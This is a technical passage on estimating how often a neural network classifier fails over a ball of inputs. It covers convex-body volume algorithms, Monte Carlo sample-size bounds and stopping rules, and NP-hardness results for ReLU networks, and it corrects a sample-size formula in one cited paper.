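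Even with this information, a deterministic algorithm can't approximate the volume well with a reasonable number of queries. Elekes (1986), in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume*, proved this with an argument that fits in a paragraph. Run the algorithm on a round ball of radius 1 and record the m points it asks about. Now replace the ball by the convex hull of the recorded points that lie in it, which is the smallest convex body containing them. The algorithm gets the same answers as before, so it asks the same questions and returns the same result. But the hull fills at most m/2ⁿ of the ball. (To satisfy the guarantee of an inner ball, one adds 2n more points to the hull, which changes little.)

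The hull is so small because small balls cover it, one for each recorded point. Each small ball has the line from the centre of the original ball to its recorded point as a diameter, so its radius is at most 1/2 and its volume is at most 1/2ⁿ of the original ball's. If a point x lies in none of the small balls, then every recorded point lies on the centre's side of the flat surface that passes through x at right angles to the line from the centre to x. The hull then lies on that side too, so x is not in it.

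With n = 100 and a billion queries, the hull fills less than 10⁻²⁰ of the ball. The algorithm can't distinguish the two bodies, so its lower and upper bounds must differ by a factor of more than 10²⁰. *Computing the Volume is Difficult* (Bárány and Füredi, 1987) strengthened this result by showing that, for any polynomial-time algorithm, there is a body for which the upper bound is at least (cn/log n)ⁿ times the lower bound, where c is a constant. An algorithm by Lovász achieves a ratio of nⁿ for bodies that are symmetric about their centre, so little room for improvement remains.

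These lower bounds are on the number of queries, so they don't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but they don't apply to an algorithm that can read a description of the body. Vempala's 2022 slides, *The Manifold Joys of Sampling in High Dimension*, list as an open problem whether a deterministic algorithm can estimate the volume of an explicitly given flat-sided body in polynomial time.

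Elekes's construction doesn't work against random queries, because building the hull requires predicting which points the algorithm will query. If the algorithm draws points at random from the ball, nearly all of them will fall outside any hull chosen in advance, which shows that the body isn't the whole ball.

### Why sampling from an enclosing box fails

A randomized estimate can still take a lot of computation. The simplest random method encloses the body in a box, draws points uniformly from it, and multiplies the box's volume by the share of points that land in the body. For a round n-dimensional ball in the smallest cube that contains it, the expected share is πⁿᐟ² / (2ⁿ Γ(n/2 + 1)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

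| Dimension | Share of the cube that the ball fills | Average number of draws per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.000000025 | 41 million |
| 100 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 5 × 10⁶⁹ |

The ball fills so little of the cube because most of the cube's volume is far from the centre. A random point of the cube typically lies about √(n/3) radii from it, which is 2.6 radii when n = 20. Enclosing the body in a ball instead of a box doesn't help in general. In *Lecture 22*, Vempala and Fahrbach (2017) give the example of a cube inside a ball, where sampling again needs exponentially many points.

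In 20 dimensions, even a million draws will probably all miss the ball, giving a useless estimate of 0 for its volume.

### A product of moderate ratios

Dyer, Frieze and Kannan (1989), in *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies*, found a way to avoid estimating a tiny share directly. They write it as a product of many ratios, none of which is small, and estimate each one separately. The version in Vempala and Fahrbach's notes has these steps:

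1. Stretch and shift the body K so that it contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a ball of radius R around the same centre. Record how much the stretching changes the volume.
2. Let K₀ be the ball of radius 1, and let Kᵢ be the part of K within distance 2^(i/n) of the centre. These bodies grow until one of them, Kₘ, is all of K. This takes about n log₂ R steps.
3. Draw random points from each Kᵢ and record the share that also lies in Kᵢ₋₁.
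4. Start with the known volume of K₀ and divide it by each of the m shares. The result is an estimate of the volume of K.

Every share in step 3 is at least 1/2, because shrinking Kᵢ towards the centre by a factor of 2^(1/n) halves its volume and the shrunken copy fits inside Kᵢ₋₁. The copy stays in K because K is convex and contains the centre, and it lies within the smaller radius. Dyer and colleagues use a slightly different sequence, which starts from the outer ball and has ratios of at least 1/4.

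Each estimated share has an error, and these errors combine when we divide by all the shares. Vempala and Fahrbach show that the combined error is manageable if the number of points per body grows in proportion to m/ε², where ε is the relative error. For a confidence level of 3/4, 8m/ε² points per body are enough. Dyer and colleagues begin with R = √n(n + 1), which gives m = 132 in 20 dimensions and m = 999 in 100. With ε = 0.1, the total over all bodies is about 14 million points in 20 dimensions and 800 million in 100. Sampling from the cube in 100 dimensions would need about 5 × 10⁶⁹ draws to hit the ball once. Repeating the whole procedure and taking the median of the results raises the confidence level.

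Step 3 requires drawing uniform points from Kᵢ, and sampling from a box would bring back the original problem. Dyer and colleagues use a random walk instead. They divide space into tiny cubes and start the walk in one that meets the body. At each step, the walk stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks one of the 2n neighbouring cubes at random and moves there if the cube meets a slightly enlarged copy of the body. After enough steps, the walk is almost equally likely to be in any of the permitted cubes, wherever it started.

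The main difficulty is to prove that a polynomial number of steps is enough. A walk in a body shaped like a dumbbell could spend a very long time at one end before reaching the narrow neck. Convex bodies have no such necks. By an isoperimetric inequality, any surface that divides a convex body into two large parts must itself be large, so the walk has a reasonable chance of crossing from either part to the other. Dyer and colleagues combine this with a theorem by Sinclair and Jerrum to show that each step multiplies the deviation from uniformity by at most 1 − 1/(10¹⁷n¹⁹), so convergence is slow but takes only a polynomial number of steps.

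### From n²³ to n³

The complete algorithm solves a number of convex optimisation problems that grows like n²³, ignoring logarithms. Lovász and Simonovits convert this to about n²⁷ membership queries. Later work, which they also describe, reduced the exponent, partly through sharper isoperimetric inequalities. Applegate and Kannan reached n¹⁰ by replacing the sharp boundary of the body with a gradual one, so that corners hinder the walk less. Dyer and Frieze reached n⁸, partly by showing that the errors in the ratios are nearly independent and so accumulate more slowly. Lovász and Simonovits reached n⁷. Their version needs only two thirds of the inner ball to lie in the body and two thirds of the body to lie in the outer ball.

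The ball walk, which Lovász introduced in 1990, replaces the tiny cubes. It picks a random point within a fixed distance of the current one and moves there if the point is in the body. Hit-and-run, another walk, draws a random line through the current point and moves to a random place on the part of the line inside the body.

Vempala's slides list n⁵ queries for 1997, n⁴ for 2003 and n³ for 2021. The 2021 algorithm, by Jia, Laddha, Lee and Vempala, takes n³ queries times a factor that depends on how narrow a neck a well-rounded convex body can have. The KLS conjecture (after Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits) is that a single constant bounds this factor in every dimension. In 2022 Klartag and Lehec proved that the factor grows at most like a power of log n, so the algorithm takes n³ queries up to logarithmic factors.

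The constants in these theorems are very large, but implementations can work with far fewer steps than the theorems require. Emiris and Fisikopoulos (2013), in *Efficient Random-Walk Methods for Approximating Polytope Volume*, used a hit-and-run walk whose number of steps grows linearly with the dimension. They estimated the volumes of cubes and similar bodies in up to 100 dimensions to within 2% in about 20 minutes, while general software for exact volumes could not handle more than about 15 dimensions. The theorems don't guarantee this accuracy for such short walks, so the evidence for it comes from tests on bodies whose volumes are known.

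### What Simonovits's survey calls exponential

Huang and colleagues cite Simonovits's survey of this literature for their remark on Monte Carlo. The word "exponentially" appears once in the survey's abstract, describing the number of "oracle questions" that a deterministic algorithm needs. The polynomial-time alternative in the abstract, the algorithm of Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, is itself a Monte Carlo method, so the citation doesn't support the remark.

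### Failure regions that aren't convex

The random-walk algorithm applies directly to a classifier with one weighted sum, because a flat cut through a ball leaves a convex region. It also works for a linear classifier with many labels, which computes one weighted sum per label and chooses the largest. The points given any one wrong label satisfy linear inequalities, so they form a convex region within the ball. One can estimate the volume of each such region separately and add the results. If every estimate has a relative error of at most ε, so does the sum. For these classifiers, p can therefore be approximated to within a relative error of ε in polynomial time, even when p is extremely small.

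A ReLU network divides the ball into flat-sided pieces and acts as a linear classifier on each, so the failures within a piece that share a label also form a convex region. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and treating them one by one then takes exponential time. If the failure region is treated as a single body instead, the algorithm fails in three places.

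The algorithm needs a ball inside the region to start from. For a ReLU network, even deciding whether a failure exists is NP-hard.

The ratios can also be tiny, because the failure region may consist of small patches near the surface of the input ball. Growing the radius by a factor of 2^(1/n) can then make the failing volume go from zero to positive, or multiply it by a very large factor. Multilevel splitting, a rare-event method, also multiplies ratios, but it cannot rely on convexity to keep them from being small.

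Finally, the walk can get stuck. With 784 inputs grouped into 392 pairs, the sign construction can produce a network that is wrong when the two inputs in every pair have opposite signs. The formula has only 784 short clauses but 2³⁹² (about 10¹¹⁸) satisfying assignments. If the classifier is wrong only where g(x) > 0.1 on the cube from −1 to 1, every coordinate of a failing point is at least 0.1 from 0, and the failure region consists of about 10¹¹⁸ separate cubes. To move from one to another, a walk must change the signs of at least two coordinates at once, which requires a jump of more than 0.28. The ball walk takes steps of roughly 1/√n, or 0.036 here, so it never leaves the cube it starts in, and its points give no information about how many other cubes there are.

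A better walk might handle this example. But estimating p with bounded relative error is NP-hard for networks built by the sign construction, so no polynomial-time method can do it for every ReLU network unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

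## What random sampling guarantees, and where dimension enters

Estimating p within an additive error is easy for every network, although estimating it within a relative error is NP-hard for some. At 99.9% confidence, plain Monte Carlo needs 38,005 draws to estimate p within 0.01, whether the ball has 10 dimensions or 150,000. A computer can draw uniform points from the ball directly, so the method doesn't need a random walk.

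### Additive error

Plain Monte Carlo makes N random draws and counts the number S that the classifier gets wrong. S behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The dimension of the ball, the size of the network and the shape of the failure region affect S only through p.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the share S/N is far from p. For yes-or-no draws the proof takes three steps:

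1. For any t > 0, S is at least N(p + ε) exactly when e^(tS) is at least e^(tN(p + ε)). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of e^(tS) divided by e^(tN(p + ε)). Because the draws are independent, the mean is (1 − p + peᵗ)ᴺ.
2. The logarithm of 1 − p + peᵗ is at most tp + t²/8. At t = 0 the logarithm is 0 and has slope p, and its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) with q between 0 and 1, which never exceeds 1/4.
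3. The probability is therefore at most e^(−N(tε − t²/8)). Choosing t = 4ε makes this as small as possible, namely e^(−2Nε²).

The same argument works for shares that are too low, so the estimate misses p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 7.601/0.0002, or 38,005 draws after rounding up. Making ε ten times smaller would take 100 times as many draws, while making δ ten times smaller would add only 11,513.

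Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, note that this sample size guarantees the error and confidence level but can be larger than necessary when p is small. The usual normal approximation gives about 27,000 draws if p is ½ and about 1,100 if p is 0.01. However, it is exact only in the limit of many draws, and using it requires some idea of p.

Researchers use the additive guarantee when exact computation is #P-hard. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study networks that control an agent and keep a memory of what it has observed. They want to know what share of the possible memory states leads to an unwanted action. They show that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, so they allow an additive error and use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample size.

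### Drawing a point from the ball

Dimension does affect how long each draw takes, because the computer must generate n coordinates and the network must process them. A 224 × 224 colour image has 192 times as many coordinates as a 28 × 28 grey one. The time to draw and classify one point grows only polynomially with n and the size of the network, and the total time is N times that.

For a cube, one draws each coordinate independently and uniformly. For a round ball of radius r, there is a direct method with three steps:

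1. Draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. Divide them all by √(sum of their squares). This gives a uniformly random direction, because the joint density of the normal numbers depends only on their distance from the origin.
3. Draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and multiply the direction by rU^(1/n).

The exponent is 1/n because a fraction (s/r)ⁿ of the ball's volume lies within distance s of the centre. When n = 784, half of all draws land in the outermost 0.09% of the radius.

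Huang and colleagues use a version of this method that computes U from the normal vector's length, which is independent of its direction. For the ℓ1 ball, they sort n uniform numbers between 0 and r, take the gaps between neighbours (starting from 0), and give each gap a random sign. The method for the round ball also extends to other norms, which they consider difficult in high dimensions. For an ℓq norm, one draws numbers with density proportional to e^(−|t|^q) and divides them by their ℓq length in step 2.

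### When no draw fails

If the classifier is right on all N draws, we can put a much tighter upper bound on p than Hoeffding's inequality gives. The probability of N correct draws is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). If p were at least ln(1/δ)/N, this probability would be at most δ. So N correct draws show, with confidence 1 − δ, that p is below ln(1/δ)/N. At 95% confidence, this bound is about 3/N.

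To show with 99.9% confidence that the misclassified fraction p is at most one in a million, one needs ln(1000)/0.000001, or about 6.9 million, random draws, all classified correctly. Using Hoeffding's inequality with ε = 0.000001 would take 3.8 trillion draws.

The 99.9% describes the procedure. If p is one in a million or more, a run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding no failures. A network with p just below the limit can still fail the test. Even if p is one in ten million, the chance that all 6.9 million draws are correct is only about 50%.

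*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies the same formula to the units inside a network. It records each unit's smallest and largest values over the draws and treats them as limits that hold for nearly all other inputs. The formula is correct for a single limit, but two limits together need more draws. For example, 59 draws are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of inputs give a unit a value above its recorded maximum. The same 59 draws give only 80% confidence that at most 5% of inputs give a value outside the whole recorded range, and reaching 95% confidence takes 93 draws.

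### An exact interval for any number of failures

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. If k of N draws fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and the lower limit is the value at which k or more would have probability δ/2. (If k = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k = N, the upper limit is 1.) The upper limit falls below the true p only when k is so low that a count of k or fewer has probability less than δ/2 under the true p, which happens with probability at most δ/2. Similarly, the lower limit exceeds the true p with probability at most δ/2, so the interval contains p with probability at least 1 − δ. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for any N.

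The table compares this interval with Hoeffding's for 38,005 draws and 99.9% confidence.

| Failures | Clopper-Pearson interval | Hoeffding interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.0002 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 38 | 0.00055 to 0.0017 | 0 to 0.011 |
| 380 | 0.0084 to 0.0118 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 19,002 | 0.4916 to 0.5084 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

Hoeffding's formula is useful for choosing N in advance because it holds for every p. After sampling, the Clopper-Pearson interval is better to report.

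### Relative error

The standard deviation of the share S/N is √(p(1 − p)/N). Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, sets this equal to εp and obtains

N = (1 − p) / (ε²p).

For small p, the number of samples N therefore grows as 1/(ε²p). With p = 0.000001 and ε = 0.1, N is about 100 million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for engineering simulations: if p is about 10⁻ʳ, an error of 10% takes 10^(r+2) samples. This 10% is one standard deviation, so the estimate misses by more than that about a third of the time. By the normal approximation, keeping the relative error within ε with probability 1 − δ requires multiplying N by about 2 ln(2/δ).

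Since p is unknown, this formula can't determine N in advance. *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision* (Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski, 2013) shows that no sample size fixed in advance guarantees a small relative error for every positive p. For any fixed N, some p is so small that N draws would almost certainly contain no failures, whether the failure rate were p or 10p. The method would then almost always return the same estimate for both rates, and no number is within 10% of both p and 10p.

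### A stopping rule that doesn't need p

Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross solved this problem in 1995 by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of draws. In their method, one chooses ε and δ, computes

k = 1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + ε) ln(2/δ) / ε²

and rounds it up. One then draws points until k of them have failed and returns k divided by the number of draws. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, k is 2,404.

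Huber explains why k doesn't depend on p. The number of draws to the next failure has mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p, so the standard deviation never exceeds the mean, however small p is. Averaging k of these waiting times reduces the relative spread to at most 1/√k, or about 2% for k = 2,404. The value of p affects only the number of draws the procedure takes, which averages k/p.

Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, found a gap in the original proof. Chen then proved the rule correct by another route and showed that a smaller k is enough. For ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, k is 1,676 failures under the original formula, 1,204 under Chen's simplest formula, and 1,093 under Gajek and colleagues' condition.

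The Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme, which Huber introduced in *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013), needs only k = 661 misclassified points. It replaces each waiting time of R draws with the sum of R exponential random numbers with mean 1. This sum is itself exponentially distributed, with mean 1/p. The distribution of the relative error is then the same for every p, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient k directly.

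No method can do much better if all it learns is whether each independent draw failed. Gajek and colleagues prove that for small p, ε and δ any such method needs about

2 ln(1/δ) / (ε²p)

draws on average, and that their own rule matches this. The proof considers two failure fractions, p/(1 + ε) and p/(1 − ε), which a correct method must be able to tell apart. Each draw provides very little evidence for doing so, about ε²p/2 on a logarithmic scale, and the method must collect about ln(1/δ). The match is exact only in the limit. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, their rule needs 1,595/p draws on average, and the lower bound for small p is about 617/p.

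The rule never stops if p is zero. A user can cap the number of draws at N, and if none of them fails, the limit ln(1/δ)/N on p still applies.

### Exponentially small fractions

If p can be as small as 2⁻ᵈ, the average number of samples needed can grow in proportion to 2ᵈ. The sign construction produces such cases. A formula with 50 variables and one satisfying assignment gives a network with 50 inputs and p = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The table shows how long four tasks would take for this network if a computer classifies a million points per second. The confidence level is 99.9%, except in the second row, which gives an average.

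| Task | Draws | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate p within an additive error of 0.01 | 38,005 | 0.04 seconds |
| Find one failure | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| Exclude p ≥ 2⁻⁵⁰ if no draw fails | 7.8 × 10¹⁵ | 250 years |
| Estimate p within a relative error of 0.1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 57,000 years |

The stopping rule still works in principle, with k = 1,595 as for any other p. But only the additive estimate takes little computation, and it will almost certainly be 0.

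Sampling can efficiently estimate the number of satisfying assignments only if that number is within a polynomial factor of 2ⁿ, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington.

High dimension alone does not make p small. A classifier that is wrong on one side of a flat cut through the centre has p = ½ in every dimension, and the square with a missing corner had p = 0.000001 with only two inputs. But for some failure regions, p shrinks exponentially as n grows. If a flat cut lies halfway between the centre and the surface of a round ball, the part beyond it is 5/32 of the ball in three dimensions and less than 10⁻⁴⁹ of it in 784 dimensions.

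Fractions well above 2⁻⁵⁰ can be too small for plain sampling. Webb and colleagues used five billion draws in some experiments but obtained plain Monte Carlo results only where failures were not too rare. A count of 1,595 failures in five billion draws corresponds to a p of about 0.0000003. Rare-event methods are meant for smaller fractions.

### The threshold question

Deciding whether p is below a limit takes enough draws to tell p apart from the limit. The table gives the approximate number of draws for a limit of 0.01 if each kind of wrong answer may have a probability of up to 0.001. The calculation uses the normal approximation and assumes that the user knows the size of the gap between p and the limit.

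| True p | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11,000 |
| 0.02 | 5,500 |
| 0.011 | 400,000 |
| 0.0101 | 38 million |
| 0.01001 | 3.8 billion |

If the gap between p and the limit is ten times narrower, it takes about 100 times as many draws to tell whether p is below the limit, and if p equals the limit, no number of draws is enough. For networks built from formulas with n variables, p can differ from ½ by only 2⁻ⁿ, so the number of draws needed to decide whether p is below ½ can grow like 4ⁿ.

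The user doesn't know the gap, but can check the Clopper-Pearson interval after 1,000 draws, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, and stop when the interval excludes the limit. To keep the total probability of error below δ, the first check uses an error probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, halving each time. Sampling then stops early if the network is clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

Alternatively, one can specify a margin η in advance. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, require a "yes" if p is at most θ and a "no" if p is above θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Either answer is acceptable if p is in between. The direct approach, which they describe as common, takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is over 55 million draws, which would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor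 for a large image network. The constant 12 is larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, with a cutoff halfway between θ and θ + η, shows that 2 ln(1/δ)/η² draws are enough, or 9.2 million in this example. Baluta and colleagues' tool, PROVERO, reduces the number of draws by adjusting its tests as it runs.

The test by Huang and colleagues also uses a margin, but their formula for N mistakenly uses the variance of a single draw, p(1 − p), instead of the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). For a limit of 0.01, a margin of 0.005 and error probabilities of 0.001, their formula gives 891 draws, although they describe N as in the tens of thousands. The corrected formula gives about 11,000. With 891 draws, the test accepts a network if at most seven of them fail, so a network with p exactly 0.01 passes about 33% of the time instead of the intended 0.1%.

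The running times suggest that the experiments used the incorrect formula. Testing one network took 3.34 seconds at a limit of 0.001 and 0.30 seconds at 0.01, which fits the 8,991 and 891 draws that formula gives. The corrected formula would give nearly equal numbers of draws for the two limits. It requires more draws, but N still doesn't depend on the dimension.

### Is Monte Carlo exponential in the dimension?

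If the error is additive, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws are enough for every network and every ball, whatever the dimension. Huang and colleagues claim that Monte Carlo approximation with a fixed error bound is exponential in the dimension in the worst case, which is therefore false for additive error.

Estimating p, the misclassified fraction of the ball, to within a fixed relative error can require exponentially many random draws in the dimension n, because some networks have p = 2⁻ⁿ. If p is at least 0.001, 1.6 million draws are enough on average for a relative error of 0.1 at 99.9% confidence, in any dimension.

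Two other procedures are exponential in the dimension even when p is large. One samples a round ball by drawing points from the cube around it and discarding those that fall outside the ball. The direct method makes this unnecessary. Other lecture notes from the University of Washington give the general rule that the number of draws is proportional to the size of the enclosing set divided by the size of the inner set. This ratio is 1/p when the inner set is the failure region.

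The other is checking every point of a grid with fixed spacing. The 10,201-point grid in the example by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues has 101 values for each of two inputs. With ten inputs, the same spacing would give 101¹⁰ points, or about 10²⁰. Random sampling avoids this growth because it only estimates how much of the ball fails. It doesn't cover the ball, so it may miss a small failure region completely.

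### Conditions for the guarantees

The formulas assume the draws are independent. Successive points of a random walk are not, so 38,005 of them can contain much less information than 38,005 independent draws. Baluta and colleagues add that the network must not carry information from one run to the next. A network that adjusts its internal scaling to the other images in a batch, as some do during training, violates this condition. A network that makes random choices is acceptable if it makes them independently in each run, although p then also averages over those choices.

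The network must also be fixed before the sampling starts. If engineers retrain it until it classifies a particular set of draws correctly, those draws no longer give a fair estimate of p. The same problem arises if they test 1,000 networks on the same draws and report only the best result. In both cases they need new draws for the final network.

The result applies only to the distribution the draws came from. Changing the norm or the radius changes p, and so does moving out-of-range pixel values to the nearest permitted value, because many points then lie on the boundary. Marzari and Marchesini describe a more serious mismatch. Most of the memory states in their enclosing region can never occur in use, so uniform draws from the whole region give misleading results. They train a second classifier to recognise the states that can occur, so the accuracy of their estimate also depends on that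 classifier.

The user must choose the number of draws, or the rule for stopping, in advance. If the user recalculates an ordinary 99.9% interval after every draw and can stop at any time, the interval will eventually exclude the true p. Wu and Kawai discuss this problem as optional stopping. The rule of Dagum and colleagues avoids it because its guarantee allows for a random number of draws.

Finally, testing many balls requires a correction. If someone tests 10,000 balls at 99.9% confidence each, as many as ten of the intervals may be wrong on average. Dividing δ by the number of balls, known as the Bonferroni correction, gives 99.9% confidence that all the intervals are correct, even if the results for different balls are related. For 10,000 balls, this raises the number of draws per ball from 38,005 to 84,057 for an additive error of 0.01, and from 6.9 million to 16.1 million for excluding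 p above one in a million. Wu and Kawai describe a method that divides δ unequally among several estimates. In tests on simulated queues, it needed 13% to 40% fewer draws than equal division.

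## Whether any algorithm can beat sampling by reading the network's weights

Plain Monte Carlo uses a network only to label points, and reading the network's weights as well can save a great deal of work. For a linear classifier, the weights explicitly describe a convex failure region. The random-walk method can then estimate a p of 10⁻⁴⁹ in polynomial time, although plain sampling would in practice never find a failure. The lower bound on the number of draws doesn't apply to such methods, because they use more information than whether each draw failed.

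Even algorithms that read the weights have limits on ReLU networks in general. These limits are worst-case and depend on unproved assumptions, one of which, SETH, turned out to be false in October 2026.

### Relative error

Estimating p within a small relative error is NP-hard for networks from the sign construction, because the estimate shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Guaranteeing only an answer between p/F and Fp, for some factor F, is also NP-hard, because the answer is still 0 exactly when p is 0. A polynomial-time algorithm with this guarantee would prove P = NP even if F were 2ⁿ.

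The difficulty remains even with a promise of at least one failure, which rules out p = 0. We can add k + 1 variables to the formula, one of them a switch. When the switch is off, the new formula is true whenever the old one is, whatever the values of the other k new variables. When the switch is on, it is true only if all the remaining variables are false. If K assignments satisfy the old formula, then K × 2ᵏ + 1 satisfy the new one, so p is never zero. This number is 1 if K = 0 and more than 2ᵏ otherwise. With k = 100, the two cases differ by a factor of more than 10³⁰, so an estimate within a factor of 10¹⁵ would be enough to tell whether the old formula can be satisfied.

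The hard cases all involve extremely small fractions, since the stopping rule for plain Monte Carlo handles larger ones in polynomial time.

### Approximate counting with an NP oracle

A randomised algorithm could estimate p within any fixed relative error in polynomial time if it had an oracle that answered any NP question in one step. This result goes back to Stockmeyer's 1983 paper on approximate counting. The usual proof uses hashing to thin out a huge set at random until few enough members remain to count.

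For a formula with n variables, one version works as follows:

1. Ask the oracle whether more than 3,000 assignments satisfy the formula and all the constraints chosen so far (at first there are none). This is an NP question, because a list of 3,001 such assignments is a certificate.
2. If the answer is yes, add a random parity constraint and return to step 1. To make one, toss a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it. Then toss one more coin to decide whether the number of true variables among those included must be even or odd.
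3. If the answer is no, find the exact number of surviving assignments by binary search, which takes at most 12 more questions. Multiply it by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of constraints.

The formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b) has five satisfying assignments, few enough to check the effect of a constraint by hand. If exactly one of a and c must be true, three of the five remain, and doubling gives an estimate of 6. If a and c must be equal, two remain, and the estimate is 4. The two estimates average to 5, the correct count.

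Each assignment survives a constraint with probability ½, because of the last coin. Two different assignments differ in some variable, and the coin for that variable determines whether they have the same parity. Both therefore survive with probability ¼, just as if they survived independently. So m constraints leave μ = K/2ᵐ assignments on average, with variance at most μ, whichever K assignments satisfy the formula.

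By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of survivors differs from μ by 10% or more with probability at most 100/μ. The probability that the procedure stops with μ outside the range 750 to 6,000 is below 0.003. μ falls within that range for at most three values of m, and the probabilities of a 10% error at those values add up to less than 0.24. One run is therefore within 10% of K with probability at least ¾, and the median of 57 runs is within 10% with probability 99.9%.

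For a network on a grid of inputs, the failing inputs can take the place of satisfying assignments. For a continuous cube, hashing can be combined with the volume algorithm for convex bodies:

1. Define a pattern as a choice, for every ReLU unit, of whether its weighted sum is positive, together with a choice of wrong label. The failing points with a given pattern form a convex region, so random walks can estimate its volume.
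2. Choose the random numbers for these walks once and use them for every pattern. There may be exponentially many patterns, but repeating each estimate and taking the median makes errors so rare that all the estimates are probably good.
3. Express each estimated volume as a whole number of tiny units, and give the pattern that many certificates, numbered from 1. Anyone can check a certificate in polynomial time by repeating the volume estimate with the same random numbers.
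4. Use hashing to estimate the total number of certificates, which is proportional to the failing volume.

The units can be small enough for this to work because, when weights have a limited number of digits, any region with nonzero volume has volume at least 2^(-p), where p is a polynomial in the size of the network.

So relative approximation is NP-hard, but apart from the use of randomness it is no harder than NP. Exact counting appears to be much harder. Toda proved in 1991 that a #P oracle would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP. If an NP oracle were enough for exact counting, the hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

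Satisfiability solvers can replace the oracle in practice. ApproxMC, a program that Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced in 2013, uses a solver to count approximately, but each call to the solver may take exponential time.

### The integral of a network's output

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time, but an exponential-time method could still be much faster than sampling. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025, revised 2026) addresses this possibility for a closely related quantity, the integral of a network's output over the unit cube.

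Their main tool is a ramp function with a parameter η between 0 and ½:

r(t) = (max(0, 2t − 1) − max(0, 2t − 2 + 2η)) / (1 − 2η).

It is 0 up to t = ½, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from t = 1 − η onwards. With η = 0.4, for example, r(0.5) = 0, r(0.55) = 0.5 and r(0.6) = 1. Two ReLU units compute it. Their network applies the ramp three times, which takes three hidden layers:

1. Each literal is xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ, and the first layer applies the ramp to it.
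2. The second layer applies the ramp to the sum of the literals in each clause.
3. The third layer adds up the m clause values, subtracts m − 1, and applies the ramp to the result.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, then rounding any point x of the cube to its nearest corner gives an assignment that makes some clause false. All of that clause's literals are at most ½ at x, so the ramp turns each of them into 0 and the clause value is 0. The clause values then add up to at most m − 1, so the output is 0 at every point of the cube. This avoids the false solutions of the earlier clause units, which accept the point where every input is ½.

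Now suppose that some assignment satisfies the formula. At every point within η of the corresponding corner in each coordinate, each clause has a literal of at least 1 − η, so every clause value is 1 and so is the output. These points form a small cube with sides of length η and volume ηⁿ. Setting η = 1/(2 + δ) gives the gap:

- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the integral is 0.
- If the formula is satisfiable, the integral is at least (2 + δ)⁻ⁿ.

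The constant δ can be any positive fraction, but the ramp gets steeper as δ shrinks. With δ = 0.1, the factor 1/(1 − 2η) is 21. Extra layers can produce even a steep ramp with no weight larger than 2.

### The error exponent ½

Feischl and colleagues give an algorithm the complete network and a budget of N computing steps. They ask how fast its error can fall as N grows, with a bound of the form

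error ≤ C‖f‖N^(−γ) + C²N^(−2γ).

Here f is the network's output, ‖f‖ is the square root of the average of f² over the cube, and C is a constant. The exponent γ determines how fast the error shrinks as the number of steps grows. Halving the error takes four times as many steps when γ = ½, as in plain Monte Carlo, and would take about 3.2 times as many if γ were 0.6.

They prove that, under SETH, no deterministic algorithm achieves an exponent above ½ by any fixed amount for all networks. This holds even for sparse networks with three hidden layers, weights from a fixed finite set, and a number of inputs proportional to log N.

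The proof uses the integration algorithm to decide satisfiability. Because f lies between 0 and 1, ‖f‖ is at most √I, where I is the integral. To distinguish I = 0 from I ≥ (2 + δ)⁻ⁿ, the algorithm needs N^(−γ) to be somewhat smaller than √I, so about (2 + δ)^(n/(2γ)) steps are enough. With γ = ½, the number of steps is slightly more than 2ⁿ, which is no better than trying every assignment. With γ = 0.6 and a small δ, it is about 2^(0.84n). An algorithm that achieved this running time for clauses of every fixed length would contradict SETH.

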